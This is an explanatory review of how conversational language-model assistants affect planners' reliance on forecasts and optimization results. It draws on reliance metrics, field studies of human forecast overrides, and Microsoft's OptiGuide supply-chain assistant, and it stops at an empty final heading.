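# Conversational AI assistants for planners and other expert decision-makers: when dialogue improves judgement and when it breeds over-trust

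## What a conversational planning assistant is and how reliance on it is measured

A conversational planning assistant is a language model that a professional can question in ordinary language about a forecast, a plan or a recommendation. Planners, who review, adjust and approve a company's forecasts, orders and schedules, are the obvious users, but clinicians and professional forecasters work with similar tools. Without such an assistant, a planner who doubts a number in a fixed report has to take follow-up questions to colleagues in data science, who may need days to answer.

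Suppose a planner in a carmaker's spare-parts division opens the monthly forecast and finds demand for one sensor up by a fifth in one country, which looks too high to her. She asks the assistant why the figure rose, and it answers that more cars of the relevant model have reached the age at which the sensor fails. She then asks how much stock she would need if the increase were half as large, and it gives her a number. Within a minute she has two clear answers and must decide whether to order the parts.

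### The forecast, the language model and the planner

Three parts produced that exchange: a predictive model that computed the forecast, a language model that turned questions into computations and results into sentences, and the planner. *Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a system like this for an automotive manufacturer with roughly 6,000 spare parts in more than 90 countries. A combination of statistical and machine-learning methods predicts demand for each part in each country, with an uncertainty range for each prediction. Language models use this output to write error diagnostics for technical users and summaries of risks and next steps for business users. When the task is to choose a plan rather than predict a quantity, a solver replaces the predictive model. A solver is optimization software that computes the best plan under stated costs and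 constraints.

The division of labour between the language model and the solver is easiest to see in a what-if question, which asks how a plan would change if an input or a constraint changed. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) traces an example in which a planner asks what it would cost to supply a certain retailer from a single factory. The software adds some earlier questions, each paired with correct code, and the language model follows these examples to write a short piece of code. Here, the code is a constraint that forbids every other factory from shipping to that retailer. The solver recomputes the plan with the new constraint, and the language model reports the difference in cost in a sentence. Because the solver does all the optimization, the figure is as reliable as the solver and the company's data, provided the language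 model translated the question correctly.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether a factory could be used "better", which might mean more cheaply, at higher volume or more evenly over time. Each reading leads to a different plan, and the solver will return an equally precise answer even if it is given the wrong one.

Her other question, why the forecast rose, is harder to answer because a forecasting engine does not store its reasons in words. Developers can compute a substitute with a common method called SHAP, which assigns each input a positive or negative share of the prediction. A language model can then describe those shares in prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested such narratives on unfavourable decisions about people, including credit applicants. Every narrative stated the predicted probability correctly, except those that one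 language model wrote for one dataset. The narratives were less accurate about the reasons. In 86% of the errors about a factor's direction, the language model presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a ground for the adverse decision. In the credit data, for instance, having no checking account made the prediction more favourable, but it sounds unfavourable, and the narratives sometimes treated it that way. When nothing in the input seemed to support the decision, the language model invented a reason.

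So the answer about ageing cars could be a computed attribution or a common explanation for rising demand for sensors. The two read alike, and a correct figure in the same paragraph does not show that the reason next to it is correct.

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what actually produced the output, and plausible when it convinces a reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a persuasive explanation can misstate the real grounds for an output, and that a faithful one can accompany a wrong prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a language model's explanations of its own answers do, on average, help other models predict its behaviour, although some led every predictor to a wrong guess. The average result therefore gives a planner only limited assurance about the explanation of a single forecast.

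Even a faithful explanation would not settle the planner's question. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations in this field usually concern how a model works, not how the world works. The planner can learn which inputs raised the forecast, but she would have to check the repair records to find out whether sensors are in fact failing. Afroogh and colleagues would put the effort into having experts test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, rather than into explanations composed after the fact.

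In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how much a fluent argument sways people who cannot check it. They gave high-school graduates answers to university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of them. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the correct ones and, by the study's accuracy figures, roughly 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also read an argument for the answer accepted 75% and roughly 58% respectively. The argument raised acceptance slightly more for correct answers than for wrong ones, but each group had only 25 people, so that difference is weak evidence. A planner who looks things up is usually better placed to judge an answer than these participants were, since she also knows her market.

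### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or generally trust the adviser but reject a particular suggestion.

Over-reliance means following the system's advice when it is wrong, and over-trust is the attitude behind it. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when the advice is wrong, which requires some ability to tell right advice from wrong. A planner who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well, but her reliance is not appropriate, because she would accept its errors too.

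Automation bias is one route to over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Older research in aviation and monitoring found two forms of this bias, acting on a system's incorrect advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag. For current AI, the report cites evidence from medical diagnosis and other assisted decisions, and from writing, where a chatbot's suggestions shifted both the text and the writer's opinions. Its largest example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort and when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI.

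The effort finding applies directly to planning tools. If accepting an order takes one click and changing it takes a form and a written justification, the design favours acceptance. But the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have little access to records of real use and few long-term studies. The annotation experiment is therefore not enough to predict how often an experienced planner will accept a bad forecast.

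### Two ratios for a planner's disagreements with the system

To measure reliance, researchers need to know what the person would have done without the advice. In the usual design the participant decides alone, sees the advice, and then decides again. Schemmer and colleagues built two ratios on this design. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes them under the names used here, relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) and relative positive self-reliance (RSR):

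$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the correct advice}}{\text{cases where the person was first wrong and the system right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the correct first decision}}{\text{cases where the person was first right and the system wrong}}$$

Each runs from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on both.

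A planner and her system might at first disagree on 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to place an extra order. The system is right on 14 and the planner on 6.

| | Planner switches | Planner holds firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 10 (correct) | 4 (under-reliance) | 14 |
| Planner right | 4 (over-reliance) | 2 (correct) | 6 |

Her RAIR is 10/14, or 0.71, and her RSR is 2/6, or 0.33. She ends with 12 correct decisions, twice the 6 she would have made had she never followed the system. Had she always followed it, she would have made 14, so using her own discretion left her with two fewer.

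She switched almost as often when the system was wrong (67% of cases) as when it was right (71%). A manager who looked only at her overall switching rate might miss this and call her trust well calibrated, because she switched in 14 of the 20 cases and the system was right in 14. Switching at random 70% of the time would have produced 11.6 correct decisions on average, only slightly fewer than she made. Her RSR is also based on only six cases, so one more correct refusal would raise it from 0.33 to 0.50.

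Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the system agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because agreement cannot show whether the advice changed the person's decision. This is sensible for measuring reliance, but it also leaves out errors that the two share, and a planner and a forecasting engine that use the same sales history may well share some. Neither ratio can be computed if the planner sees the system's forecast first, because there is no initial decision to compare with. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, observe that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the advice arrives, and that people who do commit to one may anchor on it.

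In the experiment that introduced the ratios, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. For half of them, the interface also highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier. The highlighting raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR stayed near 70%, so people accepted more good advice without measurably accepting more bad advice. Explanations do not reliably have that effect, and the overall rate of appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised that rate by 2 to 4 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people correctly overrode it in 40% of cases without explanations and 38% with them.

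### Trust, confidence and saved time are not decision quality

Organisations seldom have a table like the one above. They have survey answers, usage logs and time sheets, none of which can replace it.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were willing to rely on the system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in following, but following a recommendation does not guarantee a correct decision. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported less reliance on the system, while those who relied more on its explanations reported more. A tool that sent planners back to the data might therefore be more useful to them despite scoring lower on a trust survey.

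Confidence ratings have the same weakness. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who read a language model's default explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether reliance is appropriate. It also reports that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers. An experienced planner has more knowledge to help her keep to her own judgement when the system is wrong, but pride may also make her more likely to do so when it is right. Her two ratios could therefore be higher or lower than a novice's.

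Rates of agreement are weak evidence of whether people accept the right advice, although they look more objective. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a system that is right in 7 of 10 binary cases and a person who accepts 7 of its recommendations. All 10 of her decisions are right if she accepts exactly the correct recommendations, but only 4 are right if the three she rejects are all correct.

The time a decision takes is not a reliable measure of its quality. Schoeffer and colleagues define decision quality by whether decisions are correct, which excludes efficiency. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that planners saved hours and got accurate answers to their questions. Those gains are useful, but a planner can also save time by approving a bad order in five minutes instead of two days. Longer engagement isn't a sign of better judgement either. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He,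 Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared ways of explaining a system's advice on loan applications. Participants who got only the advice spent 22 minutes on average and agreed with the system in 74% of their final decisions. Those who could question a language model about the advice spent 62 minutes and agreed in 89%. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62% and 63%. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do.

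### From answering questions to placing orders

In all of these experiments the system recommends and a person makes each decision, which is advisory use. In autonomous use the system makes and carries out the decisions, with or without a person setting goals or watching. Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe several steps between the two. The simplest is looking up a fact, such as how much raw material a supplier holds. Answering a what-if question goes further, because the solver computes a whole alternative plan, though only for comparison. The next step is replanning, as when a storm closes a factory for a week and the planner asks for a new plan that avoids it. The software may also alert the planner unprompted, for example when it detects that a supplier's deliveries are slowing, and the planner then decides whether to rerun the plan. At the far end, a user describes a problem in plain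 words and the language model builds the entire mathematical model or supplies the decision directly. In 2025 the team had only started exploring that last step. They found the technology of the time unreliable for complex industrial supply chains, and they lacked tools to validate a complete model it had written.

These steps describe how much of the work the software does, but not who authorises the result. A planner might approve every order, see each order and have an hour to stop it, or set a budget and check only the exceptions. Schoeffer and colleagues count a person as "in the loop" if she can override the system's recommendations, so a planner who can veto any of several hundred overnight orders is in the loop even if she has time to read only ten.

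RAIR and RSR apply to systems at the advisory end, where each case has a first judgement, a piece of advice and a final decision. When the system acts by itself, there is no first judgement to record. Over-reliance then mostly takes the other form known from aviation, in which people fail to notice what the system did not flag. An evaluator has to compare outcomes instead, testing for complementarity, which means that the person and the system together do better than either does alone.

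## What planners do with forecasts they can override

Planners overrode computer forecasts long before they could ask an assistant about them. Companies often keep the system's original figure, the planner's revised figure and the sales that followed, so researchers can measure how often a revision helped. This research did not test language-model assistants, but it gives an idea of how good planners' judgement is without one and which mistakes an assistant would have to prevent.

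### Small changes, large increases

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply chain companies and found that larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often damaged it. This is probably because planners rarely make large changes without a specific reason, such as a lost customer, but may make small ones in response to random movement in last month's sales. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests a general bias towards optimism. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), an article for practitioners, Fildes and Goodwin asked whether accuracy would suffer at all if forecasters made half as many adjustments and spent the time chatting with colleagues.

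Those companies mostly used simple statistical systems. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied a machine-learning system at a large European retailer. They examined 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners changed about 1.5 million of them (5%). About half of the changes made the forecast better, but on average they did not improve accuracy. Large increases were frequent, often inaccurate, and generally less accurate than the rarer large cuts.

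The planners may have picked out the forecasts that were hardest to get right, so a success rate of one half doesn't mean they were guessing. The rate also doesn't account for the size of the changes, and needlessly doubling one forecast can do more harm than several small corrections undo. Planners replaced about 2.5% of all forecasts with worse ones, which is under-reliance. The success rate doesn't measure over-reliance, which depends on how many of the untouched 95% a well-informed planner could have improved.

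Data pooled from more companies show similar results. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. They found little evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Forecasters seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or only weakly related to demand.

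### Counting a promotion twice

One such cue is an event the system has already taken into account. Planners in the European retail study tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that were already in the forecast, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the logistics university where two of the study's researchers worked.

Suppose a supermarket sells 1,000 bottles of juice in a normal week. Next week's discount should raise sales by 30%, and the system, which reads the promotions calendar, forecasts 1,300. The planner sees the discount in her own calendar, remembers that such discounts add about 30%, and raises the forecast by that much, to 1,690. The shop then sells 1,320 bottles. The system's forecast is off by 20 and hers by 370.

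She was right about the discount but wrong about what the figure of 1,300 already included, and she has no way to find out from a screen that shows only the total.

Suppose she also knows that a rival shop across the road will be closed that week, which she expects to add 100 sales. The system has no data on rivals, so this is private information, meaning something relevant that the planner knows and the model lacks. It justifies a forecast of 1,400. To reach that figure, she has to adjust for the closed shop but not for the discount, although both are real and both raise sales. According to KLU, planners with this kind of knowledge, such as of a local event or a competitor's actions, have a more than 70% chance of improving the forecast.

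### When overriding raised profit

The case for letting people override forecasts looks better when researchers measure profit rather than accuracy. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a large field experiment at a chain selling car parts. Merchants could change the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm for some products, while the algorithm used the original forecasts for the rest. Letting merchants intervene raised profit by 4.92% on average.

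The gain from overriding varied widely across products. In their web appendix, which covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, Kesavan and colleagues sort the products into ten equal groups by how much each had earned the year before. The top group accounted for 66% of the total gain, and the top two together for 97%. In the third and fourth groups from the bottom, overriding significantly reduced profit. Yet among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of the higher earners and 79% of the lower earners, so they weren't focusing their effort on the products where overriding raised profit.

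Overriding also helped more with new products and those from large suppliers. Kesavan and colleagues explain the pattern by motivation, opportunity and ability. Merchants have more reason to take care over a product that earns a lot, and more room to improve on the algorithm when it has little sales history. Ability is presumably linked to supplier size because large suppliers have more information to share. For new products, the merchants' changes cut the mean squared error, a measure that penalises large misses heavily, from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, it stayed at about 2.25.

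The appendix also works out why a planner with useful information can still make forecasts worse. Let $\varepsilon$ be the system's error, its forecast minus true demand, and let $\eta$ be the planner's change. The error after the change is $\varepsilon + \eta$, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon+\eta) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)$$

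The first term is the variance of the system's own error. The second is variation that the planner adds simply by making changes of different sizes. The third is negative if she tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Her changes therefore reduce the variance only if

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon,\eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta^2$$

The merchants passed this test. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance, and the covariance of −2,065, counted twice, took away 4,130. Had the covariance been −1,000, the changes would still have tended to go in the right direction, but they would have increased the variance. The calculation shows that the merchants' changes tracked the system's errors, but not whether the merchants had private information or had simply learned where the system tends to go wrong.

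An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers had the opposite result. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a car-parts retailer that used a tool to flag underperforming products for removal from its shelves. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices. For 12 months, the retailer honoured those vetoes in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The stores where it honoured them were 5.77% less profitable. For products new to the market, however, the vetoes raised profit by more than 23%.

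The buyers learned about demand for new parts by talking to suppliers, and the tool had no access to this information. Manufacturers know early which parts are selling because owners take cars under warranty to dealers for repairs, and the dealers buy parts from the manufacturers.

The two experiments also differed in what people could change. Buyers in the earlier one overruled a finished decision, while merchants in the later one corrected an input and left the rest of the computation to the algorithm. This may explain some of the difference in results, but the tools and the decisions also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

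Some overrides have little to do with information. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, an article in FM magazine, examines stocking decisions at an automotive parts retailer, where managers overrode 48% of a model's recommendations. It estimates that 38% of all decisions were overrides the manager probably should not have made, and that in about 10% the manager failed to step in when doing so might have helped. When managers overrode the model, they cut stock 7% of the time for company-owned stores and 37% of the time for independent stores, whose owners worried more about cash and suspected the model was a sales ploy. Explaining the forecast better would do little to relieve the pressure from those owners.

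### Harsher reactions to AI forecasts

Planners' willingness to override may also depend on what they think produced the forecast. McKinley, Brau and Aloysius, in the *Journal of Operations Management*, combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one. In the laboratory, the type of model had no significant effect by itself. At the retailer, users made significantly larger adjustments to the AI forecasts. In both settings they responded to how well the system performed, and they reacted more strongly to poor forecasts from AI.

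McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, attribute the stronger reaction to people's higher expectations of AI, which make them mind its errors more. The laboratory result fits this explanation, since the researchers controlled both the label and the performance. The larger adjustments at the retailer are harder to interpret because the planners there were also getting used to a new system with unfamiliar errors, and they might have adjusted its forecasts more whatever it was called.

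Planners can be right to make large adjustments to a bad forecast. McKinley and colleagues found that managers generally lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, and that they intervened less as the system improved. But a few early failures may lead planners to rework good forecasts too, which is under-reliance. A conversational assistant might make this worse if its fluency raised expectations further, though the experiments didn't test that.

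### New products and distant forecasts

In the studies so far, people either could intervene or could not, but Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, varied how much they intervened. Their field experiment covered 1,888 products that a multinational consumer-goods company supplied to a large online retailer in China. The forecasting process had six steps, and the researchers randomly assigned each product to one of three arrangements. Under automation, nobody intervened. Under adjustable automation, forecasters could intervene at two steps, estimating the customer's share of demand and weighing the company's own forecast against the customer's. Under augmentation, they worked with the system at all six steps. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years of experience and could consult colleagues in other departments about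 promotions or changes in production.

Revilla and colleagues treated products launched within the previous six months as uncertain and older ones as established. They compared forecasts made two weeks ahead with those made 13 weeks ahead. The table gives the average forecast errors. The error measure differs between the two horizons, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Arrangement | New, 2 weeks | New, 13 weeks | Established, 2 weeks | Established, 13 weeks |
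|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| Adjustable automation | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 1.35 |
| Augmentation | 1.99 | 2.23 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

Full involvement halved the forecast error for established products 13 weeks ahead, but more than doubled it for new products at both horizons. Two weeks ahead, forecasts for established products were most accurate with the limited form of intervention. Revilla and colleagues suggest that people are good at spotting when a product with a long history departs from its usual pattern, but mistake noise for a signal when they have little history and a short horizon.

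The direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size. The figures come only from the last week of a 50-week period, in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting retail demand. The augmentation group had only 269 products, and if about a quarter of those were new, as in the whole sample, the worst results are based on roughly 70 products.

Still, the result for new products is the opposite of what both car-parts experiments found, which may be because people had access to different information. Car-parts buyers could ask a manufacturer how a new part was selling through dealers, but it is not clear that the forecasters in China had a comparable source for a product launched a few months earlier. If access to information explains the difference, a product's age is a poor guide to whether a planner should intervene, and a company would do better to ask what the planner knows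 about the product.

### What a conversation would have to do

People are not naturally good at considering what information they have that a model lacks. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025), participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in front of them. They tended to average their own figure with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. A planner who always settles halfway relies too little on the algorithm when she has no special information, because she pulls a good forecast towards her own less accurate one. When she knows that a large customer has cancelled, she relies on it too much, because she moves only halfway to her own figure when she should move all the way.

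Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box. A further intervention, which steered people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information, reduced error by 34%. An assistant could do both. If a planner asked about the juice forecast, it could answer that the 1,300 bottles include 300 for the discount and that the system has no data on nearby shops.

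It could also ask the planner a better question. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compared asking people for their own forecast with asking how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use. They proved in a simplified model that the second question gives more accurate results when people are inconsistent in how they process data the algorithm also has, and experiments with students and online workers supported this. The juice planner would then answer "100 more, because the shop across the road is closed", without factoring in the discount.

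Showing planners more of a forecast is different from letting them change more of it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) found that when users could adjust the separate components of a forecast, their changes varied widely and were the most harmful overall. Users were most satisfied with the system that revealed nothing about its workings. An assistant that invited the planner to alter each component of the juice forecast might therefore do more harm than one that told her the discount was already included.

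All of this depends on the assistant correctly reporting what the forecast contains. Language models that explained credit decisions sometimes invented reasons when the data contained none, and a similar assistant could wrongly tell the planner that the forecast left out the discount. She would then count it twice, with more confidence than if she had never asked. To avoid this, the software has to look up the system's inputs, compute the discount's contribution, and use the language model only to put the result into words.

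## Microsoft's question-answering assistant for supply chain planners

Microsoft built an assistant for its cloud supply chain that pairs a language model with a solver. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes the original design, called OptiGuide, and its first use by the company's planners. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report on the later deployment.

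### The planners' job

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, runs on servers in hundreds of data centres. Groups inside the company request clusters, which are sets of servers installed together, and give an ideal delivery date for each. A solver then chooses each cluster's hardware supplier, delivery day and row in the data centre. It minimises a total cost that includes shipping, early or late delivery and unfilled requests, subject to limits such as how many racks a site can receive in a day. It computes a new plan every hour from about 500 megabytes of data.

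Planners receive the finished plan, so they see the system's answer before forming their own. They know the business context, and either confirm that the plan meets the company's needs or override parts of it. The reasons behind a decision are hard to see because the requests compete with each other. For instance, a cluster might arrive late because the last delivery slot that week went to a different request.

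Before the assistant existed, a planner who wanted to know why a request was late asked a programme manager, who brought in data scientists or engineers. They often had to write new code and rerun the optimization, and several rounds of this could take days. According to Li and colleagues, a single what-if question took more than three people to coordinate the investigation and an on-call engineer to inspect the plan.

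Many of the planners' questions were simpler than that. They wanted to know whether a resource was available, how much a supplier's stock had varied last month, or which shipments would cross between regions. A database can answer these without a new plan, but the planners depended on engineers for many of them too.

### From a question to a new plan

Li and colleagues demonstrate the design on a small coffee company that buys beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two sites and sells them in three shops. A user might ask what would happen if supplier 1 could no longer ship to roastery 2.

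A component called the coder first writes a prompt for the language model, containing the question, background on the application, and examples of earlier questions with their code. The software can pick these examples at random or by how closely their wording matches the new question. The prompt also documents helper functions, which engineers write in advance so that the language model can carry out a complicated operation in one line of code. *OptiChat* (2025), a similar system that explains solved optimization models through dialogue, also combines generated code with predefined functions.

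The language model then writes the code. Here it needs only one line, which sets the quantity shipped on the forbidden route to zero:

$$x_{\text{supplier 1, roastery 2}} = 0$$

The software inserts this constraint into the existing optimization program. For other questions, it changes the data instead. If the user asks about a 10% rise in demand at one shop, the code multiplies that shop's demand by 1.1. The software turns questions about the current plan or past stock into database queries.

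A component called the safeguard checks the code before it runs. If the code fails, the software prompts the language model for a corrected version or shows the user an error message. Valid code goes to the solver, which computes the best plan under the new conditions. A third component, the interpreter, passes the solver's output back to the language model, which puts it into words. The user sees this answer with the new plan and a comparison with the original cost. The company's input data stay in the solver and the database, but the language model receives the results it describes.

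The same process can answer some "why" questions. In the test questions that Li and colleagues wrote, the correct response to "why are we using this supplier for this roastery?" is code that forbids the route and recomputes the plan. If the cost goes up by $200, the company uses the supplier because the best alternative costs $200 more. An engineer can repeat that calculation, which is an advantage over a narrative about a forecast. But the planner doesn't learn which constraint makes the alternative expensive, and she may need to know that if she wants to change it.

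### A wrong constraint with a correct solution

A small example shows where this process can go wrong. A retailer needs 100 units of a product. Factory G can ship up to 80 units at $4 each, and factory F up to 60 at $5 each. If $g$ and $f$ are the quantities from each factory, the solver has to

$$\text{minimise } 4g + 5f \quad \text{subject to} \quad g + f = 100,\quad 0 \le g \le 80,\quad 0 \le f \le 60.$$

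It uses the cheaper factory up to its limit, so G ships 80 units, F ships 20, and the plan costs $420.

The planner has heard that workers at G may go on strike, a risk that isn't in the model. She asks what it would cost to get at least 50 units from F. The correct translation is the constraint $f \ge 50$, which splits the order evenly and raises the cost to $450. She now knows that for $30 more she can reduce the number of units at risk from 80 to 50. With a fixed report, she would have had to guess the cost of acting on what she had heard.

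Now suppose the language model writes $f \le 50$ instead.

| Constraint added | Units from G | Units from F | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | $420 |
| At least 50 from F | 50 | 50 | $450 |
| At most 50 from F (wrong) | 80 | 20 | $420 |

The original plan already satisfies the wrong constraint, so the solver correctly returns $420, and the assistant fluently reports that the change costs nothing extra. The safeguard accepts the code because it is valid. The answer isn't suspicious either, because the minimum cost stays the same whenever the original plan already meets an added constraint. A lower figure would reveal a mistake, since adding a constraint can never reduce the minimum cost.

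The planner could still catch the error by looking at the quantities, since F ships only 20 units. This check is easy with two factories but much harder in a plan for hundreds of data centres. The assistant could help by showing the constraint it used and the quantity she asked about next to the cost.

Li and colleagues saw errors like this in practice. The language model sometimes wrote code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for example because it matched text incorrectly. If the code looked for "Factory-F" and the database listed "Factory F", a badly written constraint might apply to no factory, and the cost would again be $420. They also found that a poorly designed prompt could lead the language model to confuse "use" with "not use", or "before" with "after".

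Three years later, Cohen, Dai and colleagues (2026) raised the same concern in *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a statement by 42 researchers and practitioners, including builders of the Microsoft system. They warn that even advanced language models occasionally omit a key constraint and present the result with confidence, and that asking the same question again can produce a different output. A planner might therefore uncover an error by asking twice, though two matching answers could both be wrong.

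Language models are more prone to such errors when they write the whole analysis. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by asking each to turn 150 what-if questions into working interactive screens. Depending on the model, 17% to 45% of the attempts produced no working screen. Of the screens that worked, 36% to 82% misrepresented at least one part of the question. The goal and the constraints were among the parts most often wrong.

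In one case, the question was how much two kinds of online advertising would have to increase for sales to pass $950,000 in certain weeks. GPT-5's screen showed that the target was out of reach, with a maximum of $933,027. The code trained its prediction on all weeks instead of only the relevant ones, and tried a range of increases that barely affected predicted sales. Using their own method on the same question, Gathani and colleagues found increases that would bring predicted sales to $1,253,612. A manager who trusted GPT-5's screen would have given up on a target that seemed achievable from the data.

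These error rates don't carry over to OptiGuide, where engineers have already written the optimization program and the language model adds only a line or two. But the method Gathani and colleagues propose would suit OptiGuide too. The language model first writes the question as a short list of named properties, such as the data to use, the goal and the constraints, and conventional software then builds the analysis from it. About 52% of the lists were correct at first and 80% after a round of targeted repairs. In the two-factory example, the list would include "factory F: at most 50 units", so the planner could spot the mistake without reading code.

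### Questions with more than one meaning

A language model can also translate a question correctly under one reading when the planner meant another. Li and colleagues give the example of a planner who asks whether a delivery can arrive fifteen days earlier. She could mean fifteen days before the planned date, before the deadline, or before today. If the plan says 20 March and the deadline is 10 April, the first reading gives 5 March. The second gives 26 March, which is later than the current plan, and the third gives a date that has already passed. If the assistant answered only "yes, at no extra cost", the planner wouldn't know which date the solver had used.

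People find such questions ambiguous too. Two members of Gathani's team independently wrote down what each of 405 what-if questions meant. They at first disagreed on 44% of them, though they settled nearly all of these by discussion. One question was how the probability of leaving a bank varies for customers with one product and customers with three. This could refer to how the two groups differ now, or to what would happen if a customer went from one product to three. The answers could be very different, because customers who choose three products may have been more loyal to begin with.

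Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest training planners to ask more precise questions or having the assistant ask for clarification. *SAILOR* (2026), an optimization assistant, gave more accurate results when it asked users for missing numbers, but these users were simulated.

### What 90% accuracy means

Li and colleagues tested OptiGuide on five planning problems, including the coffee company, a workforce schedule and a delivery route. They generated questions from templates by changing the names and numbers, and had a language model rephrase some of them. The language model being tested passed a set of related questions, usually 10 to 30, only if it answered all of them correctly.

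GPT-4 scored 59% with no examples in the prompt, 93% with ten examples of the same type of question, and at most 84% with ten examples of other types. The 84% score is a better guide to how the model would handle an unusual question, because the 93% mostly reflects its ability to follow a pattern it has just been given. Unusual questions are also the ones planners are least able to answer from experience. In the deployed version, Microsoft limits this problem by telling planners which types of question the tool supports and adding new types gradually.

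Simchi-Levi and colleagues put the accuracy of the deployed system at around 90% with GPT-4. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that ten answers in a row are all right is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

If errors were independent, a planner who asks ten questions while investigating a late delivery would then get at least one wrong answer about two times in three. In fact the errors probably cluster, because a language model that misreads one type of question is likely to misread it again when the planner rewords it. Clustering makes a session with no wrong answers more likely than 35%, but it also means that some planners get several wrong answers in a row, which may seem to confirm each other.

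The 90% figure also counts all failures the same way. An error message delays the planner, while a wrong number can lead to a bad decision. Neither publication reports how the remaining 10% divides between the two.

Other assistants have reached similar scores on quite different tests. *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (Lee, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 90% for a Hitachi assistant on 100 planners' questions about a simulated network of ten shops. A second language model graded how relevant and complete the answers were and whether they addressed the user's intent. A human expert fully agreed with its grade in 17 of 20 cases, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the grading model may misjudge plausible but wrong answers, which are the ones planners most need protection from.

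Higher accuracy may not require a larger language model. *Small Language Models for Application Interactions* (2024) tested small models on a Microsoft application for sending servers to data centres. After further training on small datasets from this task, the small models were faster and more accurate than much larger ones.

### Faster answers and unmeasured decisions

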